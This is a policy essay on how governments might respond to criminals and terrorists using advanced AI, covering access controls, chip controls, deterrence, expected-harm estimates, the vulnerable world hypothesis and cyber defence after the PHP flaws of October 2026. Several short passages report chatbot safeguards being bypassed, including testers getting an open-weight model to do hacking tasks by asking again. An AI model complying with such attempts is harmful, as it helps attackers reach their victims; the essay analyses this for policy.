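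A company that sells a model widely can check who is buying. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud providers should do the same for customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Identity checks stop people who need to stay anonymous and cannot find someone to sign up on their behalf. They are much less useful against an organisation, which needs only one member or sympathiser with clean documents. Islamic State operatives, for example, supplied Boko Haram's commanders with subscriptions.

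A lone attacker with no criminal record would pass the check under their own name. The company could still give that name to the police, which might deter someone who hopes to escape, but not someone who expects to die in the attack.

### Safeguards, theft and training data

Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, screening its answers with software, and having staff close suspicious accounts. They work best against people who are impatient or unskilled. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards on all four chatbots they tested, but companies can block the tricks they learn of, so attackers have to keep finding new ones.

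Refusals are the only one of these protections that remains in an open-weight model, and users can often remove them by training it further. Sometimes they can get past refusals without retraining. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks for the British and American testers.

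Keeping closed models out of non-state hands depends heavily on keeping their weights secret. Good security probably keeps out terrorists and most criminals, who rarely have the skill to break into a well-defended company. It is less likely to keep out a determined intelligence service, which could pass the weights on to groups that work for it. It can also fail against an employee who already has access. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a plan for managing advanced AI as a matter of national security, lists leaks by staff with ideological motives among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

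The plan in "Superintelligence Strategy" depends on rival states being able to spy on and sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. The paper says that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Yet the plan also requires those companies to keep their model weights from terrorists. Both aims can be met only if security is good enough to stop a terrorist group but weak enough to let in a foreign government.

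Removing dangerous material from a model's training data still limits the model after its release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But the previous model scored only 33%, so the new one kept 48 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained, or about five-sixths.

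AISI's December result also supports this, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the simulated networks even with the material removed. Hacking is probably a hard case for this method, because a model that is very good at finding mistakes in code will find the ones that let attackers in, even if no one has shown it an attack. Dangerous biology may overlap less with the everyday work that customers want. If so, removing it would achieve more and take away less of what they want.

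The method is most useful against people who can run a model but cannot retrain it. A skilled group could collect hacking material and train the missing knowledge back in. This would take time and money, but far less than building a model.

### Chips and the nuclear comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues have a plan for keeping AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It centres on controlling chips, because governments can count chips but not copies of a file. They think the threat of sabotage can restrain the great powers, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists are able to do. The plan also calls for protecting model weights and putting safeguards on AI services. They compare these safeguards to the screening of DNA orders.

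Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also work out roughly which country it is in by measuring how long signals take to arrive from known places, and its software could shut it down if it were in a prohibited country. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect these measures to work perfectly, only to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can deliver.

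The argument for chip controls is that an actor without many chips cannot have a capable model, because the computation that goes into a model has a correlation of more than 95% with its scores on standard tests. This is convincing about training. The controls would make it very hard for a terrorist group to build a frontier model, though it is doubtful that any group plans to. But they do little to stop a group from downloading a finished model and renting a few machines to run it.

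The computation needed to train a dangerous model is also falling. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about one eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, released the previous August. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of general ability and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the ratio could be quite wrong. Still, a rule that applied only to training runs as large as GPT-5's would probably have missed a model almost as good released less than six months later.

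Chip controls might work indirectly, by slowing down the companies that publish open-weight models. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model nevertheless comes from a Chinese company, Moonshot, and is three months behind the frontier. Moonshot might have come closer with more chips, so the shortage may be helping, but a sevenfold difference in computing power has left a gap of only months.

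Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, stresses that AI differs from nuclear material. Enriched uranium is scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can account for it by weight. AI is mostly software, and private companies sell it to the public for thousands of harmless purposes. A government that tried to track every user of a language model would have to monitor a large part of its population.

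The nuclear comparison is strongest for the factories and data centres that produce a model. These are expensive and hard to hide, and few companies can make the chips, much as few countries can enrich uranium. The comparison fails once the model exists. Stealing uranium leaves the owner with less, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so the owner may never notice. Making another copy also costs almost nothing. Some companies lawfully publish their finished models, which has no equivalent under nuclear controls.

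### Is a delay of months worth having?

If denying access to advanced AI only delays it, the value of doing so depends on what defenders do in the meantime. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have similar models without safeguards.

In computer security, preparation largely means finding flaws and installing repairs. Suppose half of the computers still exposed to a flaw are repaired every two months. If a delay kept attackers from getting a model that could exploit the flaw for three months, 35% of the computers would still be exposed when they got it. A six-month delay would reduce that to 12.5%. But if it took two years to repair half the computers, a three-month delay would leave 92% exposed and would hardly be worth the trouble.

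Each new closed model also starts a new delay before open-weight models catch up. As long as that gap lasts, defenders who use the newest closed models stay some months ahead of attackers who rely on open-weight ones. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that the leading companies could offer defensive tools built on models that attackers can't yet match.

Early access reaches only the organisations that a company selects, and a small hospital is unlikely to be among them. A repair can also reveal the flaw it fixes, so a head start for defenders is safe only once the repair is on users' machines. In a test that Epoch published in October 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

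Defenders of open models object that delay hurts the wrong people. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's point is strongest for organisations with their own security engineers, but most of the likely victims have none, and an open-weight model won't repair their computers by itself.

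The events of October 2026 are some evidence that defenders do use the time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious flaws disclosed that month and takes reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were being drawn into the repairs. Lambert also expects the number of newly discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before levelling off. Defenders who are already overworked may not get much more done with an extra month.

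In the illustration above, the share of computers still exposed depends only on the delay divided by the time it takes to repair half of them. Halving that repair time therefore protects as many computers as doubling the delay. The length of the delay depends on companies in several countries, and no single government can reach all of them. A government has more say over how quickly its own agencies, hospitals and power companies install repairs.

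## Why would non-state use push a government to respond?

A government that cannot keep AI away from hostile users can still try to deter them from misusing it by threatening punishment. Such threats prevent a great deal of crime and cost much less than guarding every possible target. But they don't deter everyone, and the security argument for doing more begins with the people they fail to stop.

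### When deterrence works

Punishment deters an attacker who weighs costs against benefits if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that the authorities identify and punish the attacker, L is what the attacker would lose, and G is what the attacker expects to gain. The gain can be money, but also revenge or fame. Suppose an extortionist expects to make $200,000 and would give up $2 million to stay out of prison. The threat of prison works as long as the chance of punishment is above 10%. If AI lets the same person attack three times as many victims, the expected gain rises to $600,000 and the chance of punishment has to be above 30%. AI can therefore weaken deterrence even if it makes nobody harder to catch, although someone who attacks more victims also leaves more evidence.

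An attacker who can stay anonymous is less likely to be punished. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) points out that nobody who attacked the United States with nuclear weapons could expect to get away with it, because satellites detect missile launches and forensic tests help to trace the material. It is much harder to identify who is behind a sophisticated cyberattack, or a disease that spreads long before anyone notices it. False evidence made with AI could make this harder still.

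AI can also take the place of an accomplice. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, by Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, explains that a human mentor, unlike a bomb-making manual, can answer questions, but every conversation with a mentor might reach an informant. A chatbot answers questions without a second person learning of the plot, unless a company is monitoring its use.

Indifference to death lowers L, and so does having no territory, since a few people in a rented flat have no cities or trade for a government to threaten. Kempkey and colleagues cite Brian Lai's finding that more terrorism comes from states that are less able to punish the groups inside their borders. They also cite the Global Terrorism Index, which puts 98% of deaths from terrorism in countries in conflict. Both findings fit the idea that punishment deters terrorism, though war also gives people more reasons to attack and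 more weapons to do it with.

Some non-state groups still have something to lose. An insurgency that depends on local people for recruits, money and shelter risks losing that support if it kills indiscriminately.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes the many people who act largely out of self-interest from a small "apocalyptic residual" who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He argues that deterrence is inadequate against the residual even if the police catch every one of them, because some would go ahead anyway. Most criminals are easier to deter in principle. An extortionist, for example, wants to be alive and free to spend the money, so a realistic prospect of prison should matter. Deterrence usually fails against criminals because the chance of punishment is too low, and it is close to zero for someone whose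 own government won't arrest them.

Governments can also reduce G, the attacker's expected gain, which is the chance of success times the prize. If better passwords halve the extortionist's chance of success, the expected gain falls from $200,000 to $100,000, and a 5% chance of punishment is enough to deter the attack. Recovering stolen money, as the police did after the fake video call in Singapore, reduces the prize. Similarly, Karl Mueller lists three ways to discourage an attack in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*: make it look unlikely to succeed, threaten retaliation, or reward restraint. Mueller was writing about attacks on AI projects, many of which could be covert. Weak attribution undermines only the threat of retaliation, since good defenses work even when the attacker is unidentified.

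In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence between states will survive even artificial general intelligence, a term he uses for a broad range of current and future AI. A country that can destroy several of an invader's cities remains dangerous to invade, however good the invader's drones are. He guesses that the most worrying effects on national security will come from terrorism by individuals, groups and "groups ambiguously connected with states". If he is right, AI's greatest damage to security will come through actors who were already the hardest to deter.

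### How much harm should a government expect?

A government also needs some idea of how much harm undeterred attackers will do. Kempkey and colleagues' formula multiplies attempt rate, success rate and severity. They had no numbers to put into it, so they judged how likely each factor is to rise. They used the vocabulary of British intelligence assessments, in which a "realistic possibility" is a little less than an even chance and "likely" is more than even.

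They asked only whether more small wars, such as civil wars and proxy wars, would increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism as AI improves, not whether AI makes terrorism worse. They considered three factors through which this could happen, and the table shows how likely they judged each factor to rise in the near term and as AI advances.

| Route | Attempts | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
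| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighters bring skills home from war zones | Unlikely, then still unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Attackers plan with AI | Realistic possibility, then likely | Realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Groups coordinate through AI | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Unlikely, then a realistic possibility | Low |

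The highest rating in the table is for the success rate of attackers with skills from war zones, and it concerns people more than AI. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out five drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare, but the attacks had multiplied before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues write that only human skill has spread from war zones this way so far, but they expect AI capabilities to follow the same routes.

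They are cautious about severity because the physical steps of an attack remain hard. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. AI agents can now do some laboratory work and break into computers, but they cannot get past chemical purchase screening on their own or carry a device into a guarded building. There is hardly any evidence on coordination. Iran needed four decades to build its network of allied armed groups, and AI might shorten that for others, but nobody has yet seen this happen.

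These ratings don't measure how much the success rate would rise. "Highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80 to 90% that it rises at all, whether by 1% or tenfold. All of the ratings also assume that capable AI reaches non-state actors. Because the spread of AI drives several of the routes at once, adding them together could count the same danger twice. Kempkey and colleagues make a reasonable case that the danger is growing, but a government could not use it to set a budget.

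A budget needs numbers, even invented ones. Suppose that 1,000 people or groups are capable of a certain kind of attack, 1% of them try it each year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the country $200 million. That makes ten attempts and, on average, half a success a year:

1,000 × 1% × 5% × $200 million = $100 million a year

Now suppose AI makes ten times as many actors capable and doubles their success rate. There are 100 attempts and ten successes a year:

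10,000 × 1% × 10% × $200 million = $2 billion a year

A defence that costs $300 million a year and halves the success rate would save $50 million a year in the first case, so it would not be worth buying. Even a perfect defence would not be worth that price, because there is only $100 million of harm a year to prevent. In the second case the same defence would save $1 billion a year and leave the country $700 million better off. The defence is worth buying once expected harm passes $600 million a year.

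Most of the increase in this example comes from the number of capable actors. Ten times as many actors would be enough to raise expected harm to $1 billion and make the defence pay for itself, whereas doubling the success rate alone would raise expected harm to only $200 million, and the defence would still be too expensive. The evidence on uplift is strongest for an increase in the number of capable actors. But the example also assumes that the new actors are as willing to attack as the original ones, which may be wrong. The original 1,000 might include people who acquired the skill because they wanted to attack someone, whereas the other 9,000 are capable only because they have a chatbot.

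Governments also have good reason to consider the size of the worst attacks as well as the average yearly loss. A $200 million attack every two years and a $100 billion attack every thousand years both average $100 million a year. A rich country can absorb the $200 million losses, but the $100 billion attack could bring down banks or a government. It might therefore be sensible to pay more than $100 million a year to prevent the larger attack, just as people pay more to insure a house than they expect to lose in fires.

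### Does responding mean keeping pace?

In the case with $2 billion of expected harm, suppose the government spends its $300 million on the same AI model that the attackers use. If the model changes none of the factors, the country still loses $2 billion a year and has spent another $300 million. If the model lowers the attackers' success rate by a tenth, it saves $200 million, which is less than it cost. Offline backups that cost the same and halved the damage from each successful attack would save $1 billion.

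So the attacker's tool is worth having for a government only if it reduces attempts, successes or losses. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them first, which lowers the success rate. AI that helps investigators identify attackers would raise p in the deterrence condition and so reduce attempts, though it would probably be a different tool from the one the attacker used. Retaliating in kind is much less promising, because governments can already punish attackers with prisons and air forces but must first identify and locate them.

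Governments have often countered a weapon with something very different. When attackers drove lorries into crowds, for example, cities put up concrete barriers. Brookings' *Democratizing harm*, an older study of AI and non-state actors, calls outright bans on AI impractical but suggests that governments and manufacturers build software limits into commercial robots, which could restrict what a hostile user makes a drone do. A government could require such limits even if it owned no drones.

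In some fields, a defender whose AI matches or exceeds the attacker's may still have no defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein-prediction model, which may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American project of the 1980s to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The United States spent heavily and had excellent missiles of its own, but it could not build a shield that stopped every missile. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have a similar advantage against power grids and other infrastructure, because they need to find only one flaw that the defenders missed.

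Keeping pace can even increase the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, work on defensive AI may speed up offensive AI, since a tool that detects software flaws may also help someone exploit them. In the example, if a government published a tool that halved existing attackers' success rate but enabled 15,000 more people to attack, expected harm would rise from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. This is a reason to control who gets the tool, and perhaps not to build it, but it doesn't apply to defenses such as backups or concrete barriers.

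The threat from non-state actors can therefore justify a response, even an expensive one, without showing that a government needs AI as capable as the attacker's. Showing that would require examining the main kinds of attack and establishing that only such AI reduces one of the three factors at a reasonable price.

### The Los Alamos argument

Generous and colleagues, from the laboratory that developed the first atomic bomb, argue that American defence plans cannot preserve security in their present form. Planners have relied on building defences about as fast as science produces new threats, but AI speeds up the science without speeding up construction. The first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines, for example, began construction in 2020 and is due in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century.

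They add that threats used to be expensive to create because they required talented people, materials and time, and that AI reduces the need for all three. They give the example of searching for a new way to break codes. Six mathematicians might produce one promising idea a year, for perhaps $1 million. AI agents can generate and test 1,000 ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents an idea, $1 million buys more than three million attempts, so the search makes sense even if each attempt is a million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea.

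Trying many ideas works only when each one is quick and easy to check. A computer can test a code-breaking method in seconds, but someone has to build a new physical weapon to find out whether it works. The argument is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for bombs or germs. It also applies to states as much as to small groups, since a state can pay for far more attempts.

Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the nation's survival. They thought this might reflect only the technology of the time. Small groups had already used AI to persuade people and to make convincing fake videos, and there were early signs that it could help create dangerous pathogens.

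Their section on responses begins, "We have not found a satisfactory way of responding". They consider modern civil defence, such as a network to distribute treatments quickly after a chemical or biological attack, as well as safeguards on AI models and stronger efforts to stop people from acquiring weapons. They doubt that any of these will be enough, partly because safeguards break easily and the United States cannot control which models foreign countries release. Governments have also been very reluctant to spend money on protection against threats that may never appear.

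Unlike the others, that last obstacle is political. Nothing technical prevents a government from stockpiling treatments, so "no satisfactory answer" partly means that nobody has persuaded legislators to pay for the available answers. The technical obstacles mostly make it hard to deny attackers access to models. If access can't be denied, civil defence becomes more valuable, because it works whichever model the attacker used.

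Generous and colleagues do make one good argument, that a government needs AI as capable as anyone's to anticipate new threats. People could once guess what an enemy might invent from what their own scientists could do. But AI can explore ideas that no human team would try, and Generous and colleagues think the only way to learn what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer might discover is to run them. They propose an "AI factory" at the national laboratories, partly to give warning after a powerful model is created and before it spreads widely. Their own laboratory would presumably benefit, but the reasoning is sound. If open-weight models trail the frontier by three to ten months, a government that tests each frontier model early has that long to prepare.

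This kind of warning requires keeping pace in only a few laboratories, which is far cheaper and safer than doing so in every ministry, police force and army unit. It saves lives only if the government acts on it, which may well mean ordering vaccines. Generous and colleagues also worry about AI that no human controls, and they doubt that deterrence makes sense against it at all.

### Could one invention make the world indefensible?

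The calculations so far apply only if the country survives each attack. Bostrom asks what would happen if some future technology meant that it might not. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the nuclear bomb. Making one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Nobody knew this in advance. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead discovered a way to make one with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or got rid of the materials, and sooner or later some people would have destroyed cities, out of hatred, for money or to see what would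 happen.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present condition, in which states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have widely differing motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade.

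The threat from non-state actors depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom supposes that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear weapon with a year of work. Terrorism would get much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a disease that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably end within a few years.

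At that extreme the expected-harm formula stops being a good guide, because a civilisation can be destroyed only once. Suppose each of n people has an independent 1% chance of destroying it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^n

With 1,000 such people, the chance is 99.996%, and halving their number lowers it only to 99.3%. With ten people, halving their number lowers the chance from 9.6% to 4.9%. Nobody knows in advance which case a new technology would create. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

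Keeping pace would not help in this scenario, because a government with thousands of nuclear warheads would be no safer from people who can make a bomb in the kitchen and don't mind dying. Bostrom's general remedies are stronger global governance and far more effective preventive policing, including surveillance on a scale that critics find alarming. He also favours developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

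Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the size of the apocalyptic residual is not fixed. He argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies create many of the people in it, so opposing totalitarianism would reduce attempts at mass destruction. His main example is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution, which shows how this could happen but not how often it does. He also thinks Bostrom treats invention as more random than it is. In his view, researchers could map which technologies lead to which others and identify some civilisation-destroying ones before anyone invents them. Such a map would help a government choose its defences, although it might also help someone looking for a weapon.

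*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the need for mass surveillance. Its author argues in the comments that good vaccines, protective equipment or drugs could deal with a man-made disease if they were cheap enough compared with the attack. A commenter replied that this changes the assumption, because if a technology devastates civilisation by default, protective equipment has by definition failed to stop it. Another pointed out that inventing an antidote is not enough, because an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while the protection may have to be everywhere all the time.

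The commenters are right about the definition, but the author's point matters more for policy. A government facing a new danger doesn't know whether the danger is a black ball, and cheap protection may keep it from becoming one. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) supports this with a different argument. Nielsen once thought that whether simple "recipes for ruin" exist depends only on the laws of physics and the technology available, but he now thinks it also depends on accidents of history. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on what people's immune systems can already fight. Vaccination changes that, so a world can become less vulnerable without any surveillance.

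Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's idea with a "friendly world hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if governments stay much as they are. He sees a range of positions between the two and takes Bostrom's end seriously, partly because experts have been badly wrong about what was possible. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American military adviser in the Second World War, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

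Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue against treating risks to humanity as threats. They describe a threat as direct and looming, and a risk as an uncertain possibility of future harm. States claim exceptional powers to meet threats, so if they treat every risk to humanity as a threat, there is no obvious point at which those powers should end, and whoever defines the danger gains a great deal of authority. The dangers may still be real, but this is a good reason to distrust any argument that goes straight from "this could destroy civilisation" to a particular measure without asking how much the measure would help. Fearon similarly complains that if people debating advanced AI may imagine any capability that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats that no policy would stop.

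The hypothesis gives governments a reason to watch for technologies that let a few people kill millions, and to prepare before the evidence is complete. But none of this shows that AI is such a technology, or "black ball", even if a chatbot helps someone plan a bombing.

### Don't governments tolerate many risks?

Governments let people own many dangerous things, including cars and kitchen knives, which kill people every year. A sceptic can reasonably ask why AI in the hands of criminals should be different.

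Non-state use of advanced AI often doesn't justify an expensive government defence. If the expected harm is $100 million, for example, a government shouldn't spend $300 million to prevent it. Insurance, ordinary policing and a little more care by potential victims might be the only measures worth taking. Governments also rarely ignore the risks they tolerate. They require seat belts and license drivers, which reduces deaths without matching any capability that dangerous drivers have.

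But past tolerance is a poor guide if the number of capable attackers can grow tenfold in a few years, or if one successful attack could be far worse than any before it. Deaths from cars and knives also change slowly enough for governments to adjust as they go, whereas a defence that takes five years to build would come too late for a danger that appears in one. The reluctance to pay for protection in advance, which Generous and colleagues describe, doesn't prove that the protection wasn't worth buying, since it may only mean that voters rarely reward politicians for preventing disasters.

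This reluctance tends to disappear after an attack. In Bostrom's alternative history, banning glass is politically unthinkable until nuclear explosions have destroyed a few cities. Governments acting soon after an attack may choose whichever response looks most forceful, whether or not the calculations support it.

Private companies won't make up for a government's neglect. As Nielsen notes, many kinds of safety are close to public goods: people benefit whether or not they paid, so markets supply too little of them. A company that pays to stop a disease from spreading protects millions of people who are not its customers, so it will buy enough protection for its own staff and leave the rest to the state.

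## Does defending computer networks require AI as strong as the attacker's?

The argument for keeping pace with attackers' AI is strongest in computer security, because a model that can find a flaw in a program for an attacker can find the same flaw for a defender. If attackers have much better models, they will find flaws that defenders don't know about and so can't repair. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and the owners of the affected computers install the repair.

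### From discovery to attack

Once somebody discovers a flaw, the people who maintain the program write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and publish it. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the repair on their own computers. Meanwhile, an attacker who knows about the flaw works out how to exploit it. The time a computer spends open to attack is

exposure = days to repair + days to install − days until attack

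Suppose the maintainers need 20 days to produce a repair, a hospital needs another 25 to install it, and attackers need 30 days to build a working attack. The hospital is exposed for 20 + 25 − 30 = 15 days. If the result were zero or less, the repair would arrive in time.

Now suppose both sides get the same AI, which cuts the repair and the attack to two days each. The hospital still needs 25 days to install the repair, because it has to test it on its own systems and find a night when it can switch them off. Its exposure rises to 2 + 25 − 2 = 25 days, so it is worse off than when neither side had AI.

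The defenders still gain from having AI once the attackers have it. If only the attackers had it, the hospital would be exposed for 20 + 25 − 2 = 43 days, so matching the attackers' AI saves 18 days. Installing the repair in five days instead of 25 would save 20 days even if the defenders had no AI. Matching the attackers' AI and installing the repair faster would together reduce the exposure to five days.

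The formula assumes that both sides learn of the flaw on the same day. A defender who finds it a month earlier can subtract 30 days, which eliminates the hospital's exposure in the equal-AI case. That is why defenders are given early access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It is also a reason to want better AI than the attackers have, since equal AI gives no reliable head start.

One defender with a strong model can find a flaw for millions of users, because they can all install the same patch. But somebody still has to make sure that every affected machine gets it.

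### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that two flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. The flaws let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in.

An outside audit found signs of one of the PHP flaws in 2024. PHP's engineers couldn't agree on a repair, because the options carried risks such as breaking existing software, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to break in. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, called the delay a structural failure and asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security, Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure*.

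According to Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, the foundation got PHP into an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet in 2026, and the security firm Calif began an audit under the programme. Calif built working attacks with AI's help. This is a good argument for giving defenders models skilled at attack, because an audit with a model that could only point to suspicious code might have led to nothing, as the 2024 audit did.

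*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) dates the formal report of the worse flaw to 27 August. The engineers proposed a fix on 25 September and finished it on 18 October, after changing 390 files. Details leaked on 20 October, so they published the fix on the 21st, a day earlier than planned and 55 days after the report.

Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October (day 51), four days before the repair came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A website that installed the repair one day after its release was therefore exposed for 5 days after that attempt, and one that took two weeks was exposed for 18. AI helped to show that the flaw was dangerous, but the repair still took almost eight weeks.

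Operators were slow to install the repair for ordinary reasons. InfoQ describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the repair and how to tell whether it had worked. A browser usually updates itself, whereas PHP often reaches a server through a hosting company or the supplier of its operating system. Daubois writes that the most widely repeated stopgap dealt with only one of the two flaws. Some companies and governments took their websites offline, hundreds of them according to Greig. This blocks attacks without any AI, but users lose the service.

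Reports of the damage conflict. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes "mass activity" soon after the release, and *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an exploit that "ravages servers". But Whittaker judged on 30 October that defenders had largely averted a wave of website hacks. Most of these accounts would be consistent if attackers tried thousands of servers but got into few of them. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, since data thieves have good reason to avoid detection.

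The danger continued after the release. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, Arghire notes, and the engineers published fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5. Daubois believes much older versions also have the underlying weakness, though he has not seen a working attack on them. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further flaw that would not get an emergency fix.

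Leaving the PHP flaws alone was becoming riskier, though the audit arguably created the emergency. The flaws had caused no known trouble for years, and the leak included a picture of Calif's own attack tool. But two weeks after the repair came out, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Nobody has shown that Kimi could have found the flaws, but attackers could now search for them with a strong model that no company was monitoring.

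### What security agencies recommend

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), warned business leaders that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies asked organisations to do five things:

- disconnect systems that don't need to be online
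- install repairs faster
- deal with old systems that no longer get repairs
- limit who can reach critical systems, and check their identity properly
- rehearse for a break-in

The agencies call these five actions "not new", only newly urgent, and an organisation could do all of them without AI. They say separately that attackers already use AI to move faster and that defenders must do the same, for example to spot flaws earlier and notice unusual behaviour on a network, but they don't say how good the AI has to be. It is telling that six officials who wanted to convey alarm about AI mostly asked for ordinary security work, though their statement is a recommendation and gives no figures for how much any of the measures would help.

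Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose chief executive signed the statement, comes closer to saying that defenders must keep pace with attackers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the NCSC's position as requiring defenders to adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. The paper adds that the tools are still unreliable and hard to fit safely into working systems. The NCSC also observed in March 2026 that AI attackers tended to be fairly easy to detect. A defender who watches the network may therefore catch an attacker who has a better model, at least until models get better at avoiding detection.

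### Britain's trial and its Cyber Shield

The British government has published one of the few measured results. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search the government's published code for weaknesses. The teams made 407 findings, some of them critical. Using the models cost £13,000, or about £32 a finding. The teams repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

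One critical weakness in the automated tools behind an important public service could have let an outsider run commands and perhaps steal credentials. The models also traced problems that ran from one service into another, which the officials say traditional scanning software can't do.

The £32 excludes the cost of staff, who did much of the work. One team used six AI agents in sequence, each checking the last, and then had a person read every line and remove false alarms. Some findings were problems the departments already knew about and had contained. The officials don't say how many of the 407 were new, or how many the same people would have found without AI, so the trial shows that the method is cheap and useful but not how much the AI added.

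Their most important conclusion for keeping pace is that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it. With a well-designed process, they write, many frontier and near-frontier models do about equally well at scanning code. A government that can't get the best model could therefore do much of this work with one some months older. The choice of model may matter more for building a working attack, which is what got the PHP flaw repaired. When British and American testers tried Kimi K3 on browser flaws in July, it was far worse at building working attacks than the best closed models.

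The officials also warn that "finding isn't the same as fixing". Agents flag possible flaws much faster than people can check them, so a careless search can overwhelm a small security team with false alarms.

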